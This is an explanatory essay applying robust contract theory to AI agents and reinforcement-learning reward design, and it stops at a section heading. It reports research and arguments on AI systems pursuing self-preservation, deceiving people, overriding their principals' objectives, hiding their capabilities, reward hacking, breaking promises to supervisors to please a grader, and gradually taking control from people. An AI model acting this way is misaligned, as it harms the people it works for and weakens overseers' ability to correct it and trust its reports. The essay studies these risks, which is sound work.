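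The logarithm makes the chance of drawing a share near α proportional to 1/(1−α), which cancels the fraction 1−α that the principal keeps. Her expected payoff is therefore proportional to the area under the curve of the agent's expected output at each share. As the share rises slightly, the agent's payoff grows by the increase multiplied by its expected output, so the area from 0 to α* is at least the agent's payoff at α*. The agent can always take the known action, so that payoff is at least 61.8 − 25 = 36.8. Dividing by −ln(1−0.618), which is about 0.96, gives a lower bound of 38.2 on the principal's expected payoff.

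In return for this protection, the principal expects only 38.2 from the lottery if the agent can only take the known action or do nothing, compared with 50 from the fixed half share. The lottery helps most when the known action is costly. If the action cost 50 instead of 25, using a lottery instead of a fixed share would raise her guarantee from 8.6 to about 18.7. Kambhampati and colleagues show that the ratio of the lottery's guarantee to the fixed share's grows without limit as the cost approaches expected output. They also show that the principal can replace any nonlinear contract in a lottery with a linear one, offered with the same probability, without lowering her guarantee. The case for offering a share therefore holds even when she draws the share at random.

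Peng and Tang note that randomizing the agent's share adds nothing if the worst-case action set can depend on the share the principal has drawn. Kambhampati and colleagues think randomizing should help when the action set depends on physical facts, such as which agent turns up, because a draw made just before the offer cannot change them. It would help less against an AI provider that sees its share and then develops new methods to suit it.

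### Known averages, unknown distributions

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, proved that a share also gives the best guarantee when the principal knows every action's cost and average output but not the odds of each result. Tuned contracts are risky for her because they depend on those odds. Suppose the consultant's ordinary and hard effort always produced reports worth exactly 4 and 6, the same averages as before. The tuned contract pays only for a report worth 7, so he would earn nothing by working and would not work. Under a share, his expected pay depends only on average output, so the client still keeps 3.

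Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, gives a short argument that no contract has a better worst case than the best linear one. The principal cannot rule out that every action produces only the lowest or the highest possible output, with odds that give the right average. Only the payments at those two outputs would then matter, and a straight line through them would give both parties the same payoffs as the original contract. The line gives the principal the same payoff under any other distribution with those averages, so the original contract's worst case cannot be better than the line's. As in Carroll's proof, removing any fixed payment from the line only helps her.

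A principal who knows that her list of actions is complete needs no protection against unlisted ones, so the share she offers differs from Carroll's and is only 0.25 in the illustration. The buyer in Sreenivas and Larson's model fits this version better than it fits Carroll's. If she knows the average value of the answers each option produces but not how that value varies, she has a worst-case reason to pay a share.

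That reason disappears if she learns the distributions, and Dütting and his co-authors calculate how much she could then lose by using a share. Suppose a free action yields 1 and another, which costs 4/3, yields 3. The best contract leaves the principal 5/3, while the best share leaves her only 1. With n actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best share, so this limit is weak for an AI system with thousands of options. However, that factor also grows no faster than the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest expected outputs, however many actions there are. The same holds for the ratio between the highest and lowest costs. A share therefore does very badly only when there are many actions and both expected outputs and costs vary widely.

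Zuo extends the result to jobs with several measured tasks, where the best contract pays a separate rate for each measure. He also considers teams whose members are themselves unsure of the distributions and judge by the worst case. He finds that a single contract with a curve or a threshold can reduce everyone's effort in such a team to zero, because members cannot rely on being paid for their work when payment depends on unknown odds.

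### Agents that hire other agents

An AI system that hands subtasks to other systems is an agent to its user and a principal to its subagents. Suppose the known action in the illustration belongs to a subagent. The user pays the agent a share α of the output, and the agent, which knows no more about the subagent than the user does, hires it on the terms with the best guarantee. The subagent's output of 100 is worth 100α to the agent, so the agent's guarantee is (√(100α) − √25)². The agent may also have an unlisted way to do the job alone, and will use it if that pays even slightly more than hiring.

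When the agent hires a subagent, the user keeps (1−α)/α for every unit the agent receives, where α is the agent's share, so she can rely on that multiple of the agent's guarantee. The best share is then the cube root of 25/100, about 0.63, instead of the square root. It guarantees her (∛100 − ∛25)³, about 5.1, compared with 25 if she could hire the subagent directly. The agent at each additional layer needs its own surplus to keep it from switching to something worse, which leaves less for the user.

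This calculation gives the best share but doesn't prove that a share beats every other contract. Walton and Carroll (2022) study contracts with layers of this kind, and Kambhampati and colleagues count that 2022 paper among those that extend the case for linear contracts beyond the original model.

### Debt for an agent that searches

In Carroll's model, the agent chooses a single action. *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) lets the agent try projects one after another, learning what each is worth at a cost, before it submits a single result. The principal sees only that result and knows only one of the agent's projects. An AI system that drafts several answers and submits one works in much the same way.

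Suppose the known project costs 25 to try and turns out to be worth 200 or 0 with equal chances. Under a debt contract with a level of 150, the principal takes the first 150 of any result's value and the agent keeps the rest. The agent expects to earn 0.5 × 50 = 25 from the known project, which just covers its cost, and the principal expects 0.5 × 150 = 75. This is the known project's whole expected surplus, and she can count on it whatever other projects the agent has. If the agent finds a free result worth 100, submitting it would earn the agent nothing, so it still tries the known project and keeps the 100 in reserve. If it finds a free result worth 180, it may stop there, but the principal then receives 150.

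The best fixed share in this setting is again one half, and it guarantees 50. The agent would stop at a free result worth slightly more than 100, because its half of that result is worth more to it than another attempt. A share makes safe, middling results attractive and so discourages further search. The debt contract guarantees nothing in Carroll's model, because the agent might replace the known action with a free one that has a tiny chance of producing 200. In the search setting, the agent can try the long shot first and then the known project.

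To set the debt level, the principal must know the cost and full distribution of one project, whereas Carroll's formula for a share requires only the cost and the average. A level of 150 also leaves the agent no margin, so if the project really costs 26 to try, the agent won't try it. Lowering the level to 140 gives the agent an expected surplus of 5 and still guarantees the principal 70. The principal could also guarantee the full 75 without pure debt, by paying nothing on results up to 75 and 40 percent of anything above that. Durandard and colleagues show that every optimal contract pays nothing for results worth less than the known surplus.

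If the agent can try the same project repeatedly, as it can when it asks a language model for another answer, only pure debt is optimal. Under that contract, the agent tries until it succeeds, and the same level of 150 guarantees the principal 150. When the principal knows several different projects, she can't generally secure the full surplus, but Durandard and colleagues find that the best contract still includes some debt.

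### Learning the payment by trial

A principal who hires repeatedly can try different payments and keep the ones that work. Researchers measure what she loses while learning by regret, which is how much less she earns over all the jobs than if she had used the best single contract from the start. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies regret when the agent has only two actions and the payment must make the costly one worth taking.

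Learning a good contract is difficult because a slightly smaller payment can make the agent switch actions, as the consultant would under the tuned contract. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (2026) points out that a principal who tests a grid of payments may try a contract very close to a good one and still get a different action from the agent. It also finds that the worst-case loss from learning is higher for contracts that distinguish more kinds of outcome. A linear contract has the advantage that the principal needs to learn only one number, the share.

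With unrestricted contracts, the number of trials can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Online Contract Design With Unknown Technology* (ICML 2026) reduces this to polynomial growth by grouping similar actions. In that paper, the principal must start with a list of everything the agent might be able to do, though she need not know which of those actions are available. Carroll's principal needs only a few actions that she is sure the agent has, which are easier to identify when nobody can list all of an AI system's possible strategies.

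*Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) studies a principal who hires repeatedly and sees afterwards which action each agent took. How much these observations improve her guarantee depends on what they let her rule out about later agents. In one case they do not improve it at all, and she does best by offering Carroll's fixed share every time.

Agents may also have reason to hide what they can do. In *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026), the agent chooses which actions to reveal, and the principal assumes the list is complete. Suppose the agent in the illustration can get the same results at a cost of 10 but reveals only the method that costs 25. The principal then offers a share of 0.25. The agent uses the cheaper method and earns 15, while the principal keeps 75 instead of the 90 she could have had.

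## Agents with aims of their own and outcomes that can be losses

The analysis so far assumes that the agent gains only its pay from any action, and that the worst it can do to the principal is produce nothing. People who expect trouble from advanced AI doubt both assumptions. They describe systems that have aims of their own and could do far more damage than the job is worth. Carroll comments briefly on each assumption. The calculations below follow from his formulas but do not appear in his paper. They use the earlier example, in which the known action costs the agent 25 and yields 200 or 0 with equal probability. In that example, the best share is one half and the guarantee is 25.

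### Gains apart from pay

A private benefit is anything an agent gains from an action apart from payment. A consultant might use the client's data to win other customers, and an AI system with aims of its own might use the client's computers to pursue them. Carroll brings such actions into the model by allowing costs below zero. If no action can be worth more than b to the agent apart from pay, the lowest possible cost is −b. Adding b to the cost of every action brings the lowest cost back to zero and leaves the agent's ranking of the actions unchanged. The basic formulas then apply with c + b in place of c. The best share is √((c + b)/E[y]), and the guarantee is

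(√E[y] − √(c + b))².

Suppose b is 11 and the principal leaves the agent's share at one half. The known action still earns the agent 25 after costs. An unlisted free action with a private benefit of 11 matches that if it earns the agent 14 in pay, so it has to produce only 28, and the principal keeps 14. If she raises the share to 0.6, the known action earns the agent 35. The unlisted action must then earn the agent 24 in pay, so it has to produce 40, and she keeps 16.

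| Largest private benefit b | Best share | Agent's surplus from the known action | Guarantee at the best share | Guarantee at a half share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 35 | 16 | 14 |
| 24 | 0.7 | 45 | 9 | 1 |
| 39 | 0.8 | 55 | 4 | 0 |
| 75 | 1 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee reaches zero when b is 75, the known action's full value after its cost. The agent could then gain as much by ignoring the job as both parties together could gain from doing it, so no payment out of the output can make the job more attractive to the agent. No other form of contract helps. Carroll concludes that the model is "not suitable" where the private benefits of undesirable actions may be very large, and gives the example of an agent who might steal all the output.

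The principal pays for this protection even if the agent has no such temptation, because she can't tell whether it does. When the private benefit b might be as high as 39, she pays 80 on average for the known action, compared with 50 when she can rule out private benefits.

Rauba and colleagues cite recent evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals such as self-preservation and will deceive people to pursue them. This suggests that b, the amount of pay a system would give up for its goal, is above zero for some systems, but it doesn't measure b. If no payment could outweigh the goal, b has no upper limit and the guarantee is zero.

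### An agent with no costs and no aims

In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that profit shares and penalties work by appealing to self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and will maximize whatever their programmers tell them to.

If an agent with no costs and no aims of its own can produce 100 on average, the best share to offer it is zero and the guarantee is 100. This result depends on the rule that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor. That rule settles only an occasional tie for a human consultant, but every choice is a tie for this agent, so the rule amounts to assuming that it does what people ask. Training and instructions may make that assumption true, but offering the agent a share of the output does not help to do so.

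Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, as when a customer service agent misstates a company's policies in an unfamiliar situation. Giving the agent a higher share of the value would not correct such failures either.

Developers might try to make payment effective by giving the system an interest in its own resources. Kolt warns that this could backfire, and quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who says it would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. The formula shows how much such a conflict could reduce the guarantee. Suppose the system still works at no cost, but some unlisted action could bring it resources that it values at up to 25, apart from its pay. The guarantee falls from 100 to 25, just as it would if the work itself cost the system 25.

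An interest in pay alone would do no harm in the model, because a tiny share would be enough to motivate the system. The harm arises because a system that valued money or computing time would have reason to look for other ways of getting them. Oliver's objection therefore applies to paying the AI system, not to paying its provider.

### When the worst result is a loss

An agent with access to a client's bank account or servers can leave her worse off than if she had never hired it. Let the lowest possible output be −L, and suppose the principal still cannot charge the agent anything. Carroll notes that he set the lowest output at zero only for convenience. Otherwise, the best contract pays a share of the amount by which output exceeds its minimum:

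w(y) = α(y + L).

This contract pays the agent αL for producing nothing, which discourages gambles that are bad for the principal. Suppose she instead offers half of any positive output and nothing for a loss. If the highest possible output is 200, the agent might have a free gamble that yields 200 slightly more than one time in four and otherwise loses 100. The agent expects to earn slightly more than 25 from the gamble, so it switches, and the principal expects to lose about 50. To discourage this, she must make sure the agent loses something when she does. If she can't charge it for a loss, she has to promise it money that it forfeits as output falls toward −L.

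The quantity y + L is never negative, so the basic formulas apply to it. Its average is E[y] + L, which makes the best share √(c/(E[y] + L)). Subtracting L at the end gives the guarantee in terms of actual output:

(√(E[y] + L) − √c)² − L = E[y] + c − 2√(c(E[y] + L)).

This is positive only if 4c(E[y] + L) is less than (E[y] + c)², which simplifies to

L < (E[y] − c)²/(4c).

In the illustration the limit is 75²/100, or 56.25. Once the worst possible loss reaches this amount, no contract guarantees the principal a gain.

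| Largest possible loss L | Best share for the known action | Payment for producing nothing | Principal's payoff from the known action | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 21 | 0.45 | 9.5 | 45 | 15 |
| 44 | 0.42 | 18.3 | 40 | 5 |
| 56.25 | 0.4 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 75 | 0 | −75 |

When L is 300, the share is 1/4, and an agent that produces nothing receives 75. An agent that does the job receives 100 on average, which also leaves it with 75 after the cost of the work. If the agent finds a free action that produces slightly more than nothing, it will take that action, and the principal will lose almost 75. Even if the agent does the job, the principal only breaks even, so she would do better not to hire it.

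The limit depends heavily on what the work costs. If the known action cost 1 instead of 25, the possible loss could reach about 2,450 before the guarantee disappeared. When the work is cheap, even a small share leaves the agent with a surplus, so the principal can give it something to lose at little expense. This favors AI systems that work cheaply, provided they have no aims of their own. With private benefits, c + b replaces c in the formula. If the work costs 1 but an unlisted action could be worth 24 to the agent, the limit is 56.25, the same as when the work costs 25 and there are no private benefits.

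### Liability, insurance and limits on reach

If the agent has money, the principal can make it bear part of a loss. If L is 300 and she can charge the agent up to 75, she can offer it a quarter of the output and charge it a quarter of any loss, which raises her guarantee from −75 to zero. She could again guarantee herself 50 or the full 75 by adding a fee and raising the agent's share, but the agent would need 175 or 375, respectively, to cover the fee and its part of the worst loss. Selling the agent the whole output for 75 also protects her against private benefits, because an agent that neglects the job still owes the fee.

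A provider may have enough assets for such terms. Kolt doubts that penalties would deter an AI system, since by default it values neither money nor freedom. If developers made it value its freedom, it might resist being shut down, and shutting it down is one of the main ways to stop it from doing harm. He also cites an argument that AI producers may be highly sensitive to their reputations and might train their systems to take reputation into account. A penalty on the provider would then change the system's behavior only as far as the provider knows how to train or restrain it.

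Insurance compensates the principal without giving the agent a reason to be careful. If she insured all losses beyond 21, her guarantee would be 15 minus the premium. But the agent would lose nothing more once the damage passed 21, so the insurer would bear the cost of any gamble. The insurer would also have to set a premium that covers actions nobody has listed. It could spread the risk over many clients and refuse cover to those without safeguards. Insurance for the provider's own liability has the same weakness, unless the provider pays part of each claim or pays higher premiums after an accident.

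The principal can also limit what the agent can do, for example with a spending cap, read-only access to important files, or a rule that a person must approve anything irreversible. If these limits reduce the largest possible loss from 300 to 21, the guarantee rises from −75 to 15. The principal needs a reliable limit on the total damage, but she doesn't have to list the harmful actions. Blocking only the dangerous actions she can think of doesn't provide that limit, because a single action she missed could still cause the worst case.

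Limits on access can also make the agent less useful. If the same restrictions cut average output from 100 to 81, the guarantee would be about 5, still well above −75. Keeping the agent away from money and computing power would also reduce b.

These figures include only the principal's own losses. If the damage fell on strangers who could not sue, she would still calculate a guarantee of 25 and hire the agent. Making her or the provider liable would force one of them to take the strangers' losses into account.

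### The dispute over agency theory and AI risk

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals so effectively that people gradually lose control, and in which some systems come to seek influence for themselves. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this did not fit what economists know about agents. Economists use the term "agency rent" for what an agent earns beyond its costs. In the illustration, the rent is 25 at a half share.

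Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argued that agency rents and losses probably grow in proportion to the activity, so people who get twice as much from their agents lose about twice as much to agency problems. He thought Christiano's scenario required losses so large that people would end up far worse off than before. Economists have found that agency is harder when more is hidden, when results are noisier, or when agents can coordinate more easily. Hanson wrote that they have not found that smarter agents are worse, and that their models produce modest rents even though they usually assume perfectly rational agents. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and doubted that more capable advisers would leave the child worse off. He placed the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI is radically different.

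Carroll's formulas support the claim about scale only when everything grows in proportion. If output, cost, private benefit and possible loss all double, the best share stays the same and both the rent and the guarantee double. An agent's ability to find more actions does not lower the guarantee either, since the guarantee already allows for every possible action. But the guarantee can fall if the agent's private benefit, b, grows faster than the value of its work. With b at 11, the guarantee is 16. If output and cost double but b rises tenfold to 110, the guarantee falls to about 2.2, whereas proportional growth would raise it to 32. The formulas don't show how fast b will grow as AI systems improve.

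Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, answered the example of the child ruler with historical cases. Richard III, the supposed protector of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study places where strong institutions punish gross betrayal, and that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on whether institutions or rivals can restrain AI systems.

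A throne is a private benefit that may be worth more to a regent than anything the child could pay, and Carroll excludes cases of this kind. Punishment also matters in the illustration, because it lowers the private benefit of stealing. If stealing is worth 100 to the agent but it has to give everything back if caught, the private benefit is 100 times its chance of escape. The principal can still guarantee herself 16 if that chance is 11 percent, but nothing if it is 75 percent.

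Readers found weaknesses on both sides. One commenter on Armstrong's post said that a list of deposed children proves little unless children lose their thrones more often than adult rulers do. Another thought Hanson had addressed the average AI agent, when the worry was that at least one powerful system would turn dangerous. Carroll's worst-case guarantee is closer to that worry, though it covers only one principal and one agent. A third commenter pointed out that economists might have found no problem with smarter agents because nobody had modeled them. A model in which every agent is perfectly rational cannot be used to study what happens as agents become smarter.

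A reader of Hanson's post cited a 2023 paper by Phelps and Ranson in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. This is evidence of conflicting aims, but it cannot show how large the losses could become.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually large rents, and he said it did not. Ordinary rents could make AI systems collectively rich and influential, which would reduce people's share of influence over the future even as people grew richer. The worst harm would come later, if the systems used their influence in a conflict with people. Carlier and Davidson concluded that agency models can help estimate how much agents earn, but not what they will do with their earnings.

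This makes the agent's surplus in the first table a possible problem in itself. A principal who guards against a private benefit of 39 gives the agent a surplus of 55, when 25 would have been enough without that risk. The surplus is ordinary profit if it goes to a provider, but an AI system that can keep it could later use it against people. Carlier and Davidson suggest that competition might hold rents down, because AI systems are easy to copy. But in Carroll's model the guarantee depends on the surplus, so if competing agents bid the share down to 0.25, the surplus and the guarantee would both disappear.

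Carlier and Davidson also considered accidents, in which an AI system does something catastrophic that its designers did not foresee. Most agency models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action the agent could take. They doubted that models in which the principal is unaware of some actions would help, since the conclusions would follow almost directly from the actions the modeler chose to include. They also searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and found only two. One reader of the post noted that they had not described how they searched, although much of their argument depended on what they failed to find.

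In the comments, Hanson denied claiming that the existing research was strong evidence against high rents. He had said only that the burden of argument was on those who thought AI was different. Another comment defended simple models by comparing them to the supply and demand model, which is useful even though its conclusions follow easily from its assumptions.

In Carroll's model, unlike most, the principal does not know the whole action set, though she at least realizes that her list may be incomplete. The limit on L, which is not obvious from her assumptions, shows how large a loss she can risk and why that depends on the cost of the work. But Carlier and Davidson are right that she cannot learn the size of L from a model, and for a system that might do catastrophic harm, the size of L is the main uncertainty.

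They had a similar objection to models of delegation that restrict the agent's actions instead of paying it. Such models assume that the restrictions hold, so they cannot show whether people could confine an AI system. The increase in the guarantee from −75 to 15 depends on the same assumption.

Carlier and Davidson accepted Armstrong's point about enforcement for systems too powerful to punish, but they expected people to stop using AI systems promptly if they could not enforce contracts with them. A commenter on their post replied that people might get no warning if a system became powerful suddenly or concealed its intentions, and that they might tolerate small losses because the benefits were larger. In the illustration, an agent that can be neither fined nor sued still leaves the principal 50 on average whenever it takes the known action, which supports the second possibility. She could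 not infer from years of good results that the worst case was mild.

Carlier and Davidson discussed an example with the economist Daniel Garrett that neither formula covers. It is loosely based on one in a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A principal rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide and expects it to capture the gas. Instead, the system finds a chemical reaction that reduces carbon dioxide but indirectly kills everyone. The contract α(y + L) discourages a loss only if the loss lowers y, the measured output that determines the payment. In this example y is high, so the system would receive its full reward even though everyone dies.

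## Reward in training compared with payment

The carbon dioxide example treats a training reward as if it were a payment. Carroll's principal has a reason to offer only a share of the value, because she pays the agent with her own money. A designer who trains a system by reinforcement learning lacks that reason, since she gives up nothing when she awards a high score.

### The terms of the contract in training

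| In the contract model | In reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Principal | Designer, who decides how to score responses |
| Agent | System under training |
| Action | Policy, the rule that gives each possible response its probability |
| Known actions | What the system did before training and in tests |
| Payment w(y) | Reward, a number that steers the training algorithm |
| Agent's cost c | Points that the designer deducts, for example for long answers |
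| Limited liability | No equivalent, because negative rewards are as easy to give as positive ones |
| Principal's payoff y − w(y) | y minus what the designer spends on computation |

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the training of language models as a contract that pairs an action with a reward function. It treats a model that never converges on the desired output as having rejected the contract. This is a loose use of "rejected", because a consultant who rejects an offer leaves, whereas the designer can keep training the model.

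In Carroll's model, a larger share protects the principal but costs her money. Suppose the share costs her nothing. Any action the agent switches to must still earn it at least αE[y] − c, the payoff from the known action. The new action's expected output must therefore be at least

E[y] − c/α,

and the designer keeps all of it. In the earlier example, where the known action yields 100 on average and costs the agent 25, this guarantees her 50 at α = 0.5, 75 at α = 1 and 97.5 at α = 10. No trade-off remains to hold α down.

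These figures ignore the agent's cost. If c stands for computation, the designer pays for it and wants y − c to be as large as possible. She should then set α to 1 and deduct computation at its true price, so that the system's score for any action, including one she has never imagined, equals its worth to her. A human agent would have to buy the output for a fee to be in that position. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw the same comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, where selling the firm to the agent corresponds to giving a robot the true human utility function. The designer can do this without charging a fee, because the system cannot keep the proceeds, but she has to know how to write that function down.

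### When the size of the reward matters

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If one policy earns 3 on average and another earns 2, multiplying by 100 gives 300 and 200, and the first still ranks higher. The scale of the reward matters only if training also includes something that the designer does not multiply.

In the training of language models, that is often a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π₀(x) for the probability that the starting model gives response x, π(x) for the probability after training, and r(x) for the reward. The divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the responses of the trained model. With a penalty of weight β, the designer maximizes

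α Σ π(x)r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)).

To solve this, define a new policy

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(αr(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives αr(x) = β log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Put this into the objective and it becomes

β log Z − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π\*(x)).

The last sum is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π\*. Since π\* depends on α and β only through the ratio α/β, doubling the reward has the same effect on it as halving the penalty.

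*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports experiments that train two small language models to answer factual questions. The reward is 1 for an answer the grader accepts, 0 for one it rejects and 0.5 for "I don't know", and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.2. Under the formula, training to the optimum multiplies the probability of an accepted answer relative to a rejected one by e⁵, or about 148. If the starting model gave an acceptable answer only 1 percent of the time and otherwise answered wrongly, the optimal policy would give it 60 percent of the time. Doubling the reward would raise this to over 99 percent. Actual training runs in these experiments last 120 steps and may stop short of the optimum.

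The same formula covers deductions for length. If the designer subtracts λ for each of the n tokens in a response, the formula multiplies the starting probability by exp((αr − λn)/β). Only the ratio of α to λ determines how many extra tokens a correct answer is worth. At α = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the system gains by using up to 10,000 extra tokens to turn a certain failure into a certain success.

However, some training methods cancel the scale of the rewards. The experiments above use GRPO, which collects several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so doubling all the rewards has no effect. In GRPO's original form, the KL penalty stays outside this calculation, so β alone sets its weight. Implementations of PPO, an older method, often standardize a related quantity across a whole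 batch of responses. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, subtracts the average but skips the division, so the scale still matters.

Standardizing rewards can also distort the balance between value and cost. Suppose four responses are all correct and lose 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 for length. GRPO gives the shortest 1.34 and the longest −1.34. In another group, where two responses are right, two are wrong and all have the same length, the right ones get 1 and the wrong ones −1. A trivial difference in length in the first group therefore affects training more than the difference between right and wrong in the second. In contract terms, GRPO sets a separate share for each prompt, and the share is largest when the rewards for that prompt's responses differ least.

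### Rewards linear in value, and pass marks

Part of Carroll's argument survives in training. The starting model plays the part of the known action, and moving away from it is the cost. Since π\* is the best policy, it must score at least as well as staying put, which costs nothing. Write D for its divergence from the starting model. Then

expected reward after training ≥ expected reward before + (β/α) × D.

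If the reward equals the true value of the response, training cannot make the system less valuable on these tasks, because a strategy can become more common only if it is worth more. This holds for any strategy the system finds, so the designer doesn't need to list them.

A pass/fail grader gives no such assurance, because it works like a pass-mark contract. Suppose 10 percent of a starting model's programs are good and pass their tests, 30 percent barely pass, and 60 percent fail but would be easy to repair. If these are worth 10, 1 and 4 respectively, the average value is 3.7. With a reward of 1 for passing and a KL weight of 0.2, the best policy passes 99 percent of the time, mostly with programs that barely pass, and the average value drops to about 3.3. The value drops because the grader gives the same reward to results of different worth, even though it makes no mistakes about which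 programs pass.

If a task can only succeed or fail, a pass/fail reward is already linear, as is a success fee. With a third option, such as answering "I don't know", the reward may no longer be linear in the user's value. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining 0.5, a system gains by answering whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. That suits a user for whom declining is worth halfway between a right and a wrong answer. But if a right answer is worth 1 to the user, declining 0 and a wrong answer −3, a system that is 60 percent sure would still answer, with an expected value to the user of −0.6. A linear reward on a scale from 0 to 1 would give 0.75 for declining. Changing the reward for declining costs the designer nothing, whereas under limited liability a principal would have to pay the agent for doing no harm.

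### Reinforced habits and chosen actions

Carroll's agent has fixed preferences, reads the contract and picks the action that pays best. A training algorithm changes the agent itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people who describe systems as seeking reward confuse these two processes. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that behavior, such as recognizing trash and moving toward it. The robot may later learn what the button does, but no interest in the button has been reinforced, so it has no motive to seize it. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" suggests pleasure.

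Turner argues that although training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward, such as tidying rooms. He points out that evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly care about other things. He is not persuaded by theorems that say a learning system will converge on the policy with the most reward, because they require the system to try everything, which no sensible system would do. He restricts his claim to a family of methods that includes PPO, and allows that training could reinforce thoughts about reward in a system that already acts on them. One commenter agreed that trained policies probably do not purely optimize anything, but doubted that they would depart from optimizing reward in the ways Turner described.

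That exception is important for language models because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledges in his essay that he had not analyzed this case.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, have since tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes a grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the task.

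The late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Both sets of documents also made the early version break the promise less often than before, probably because they made honesty more salient by discussing it so much. Across 14 evaluations of coding style, sensitivity to the grader rose on average over the run, though the strength of the trend varied. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a copy trained to reward hack, which means raising its score without producing the intended result. Beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behavior by 33 percentage points and the copy's by 86.

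This does not refute Turner. His "reward optimizer" would choose reward over finishing the task if it could have only one. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior, even if it wants a high score only to protect some other goal. But their late o3 version behaves more like Carroll's agent than the early one does, since it changes its action when the apparent terms change.

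The designer can leave the dispute open for the tasks used in training. She can compare average rewards before and after the run, and if the reward is linear in true value and has not fallen, the value has not fallen either, whatever moved the system. A consultant has the same reason to work for as long as the contract lasts, but after training, a system carries its habits into situations where nobody is scoring it. Habits that earned the same reward in training can lead to different behavior there. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. No choice of α can prevent this, because both habits earn the same reward as long as the coin is on the right.

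### Work that nobody measures

So far the reward has equaled the value of the work, or at least depended on whether the work passed. Designers usually have to reward an imperfect measure of that value instead. For example, a reward model that scores helpfulness may favor long answers, as Stanczak and colleagues note, and the system then learns to be verbose.

Economists know this problem from jobs in which only some of the work is measurable. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Such pay may get teachers to work harder on basic skills, but critics feared that it would draw them away from curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests do not capture. In the model, the agent divides effort between a measured and an unmeasured activity, and effort on one makes effort on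 the other more burdensome. For an agent who does not mind risk, the best rate of pay for each unit of measured work is

α = B₁ − kB₂.

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each unit of measured work it adds. If measured work is worth 10 a unit, unmeasured work is worth 16 and k is one half, the principal should pay 2 per unit of measured work instead of 10. If k is 1, the formula gives −6. An agent that can lower its own score without effort would do so if the rate were negative, so the principal may do best to pay nothing for measured work, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

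Holmström and Milgrom also give a case where a flat wage is best. A homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not whether he works carefully, and the job is worthless if he doesn't. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads him to put all his effort into speed. Under a flat wage he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he does what the homeowner wants.

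Carroll's share protects the principal because it ties the agent's pay to what she values. In the builder's case, a share tied to punctuality would ruin the job. The flat wage works only because the builder does some work anyway and follows instructions when he has nothing to gain by ignoring them. A language model that already follows instructions is similar, so its designer has a reason to leave out rewards for aspects of a task that are easy to score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a similar lesson for self-driving cars. Speed is easy to reward and letting other drivers merge is hard to reward, so the reward for speed may have to be weaker than if speed were all that mattered.

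### Rewards as incomplete contracts

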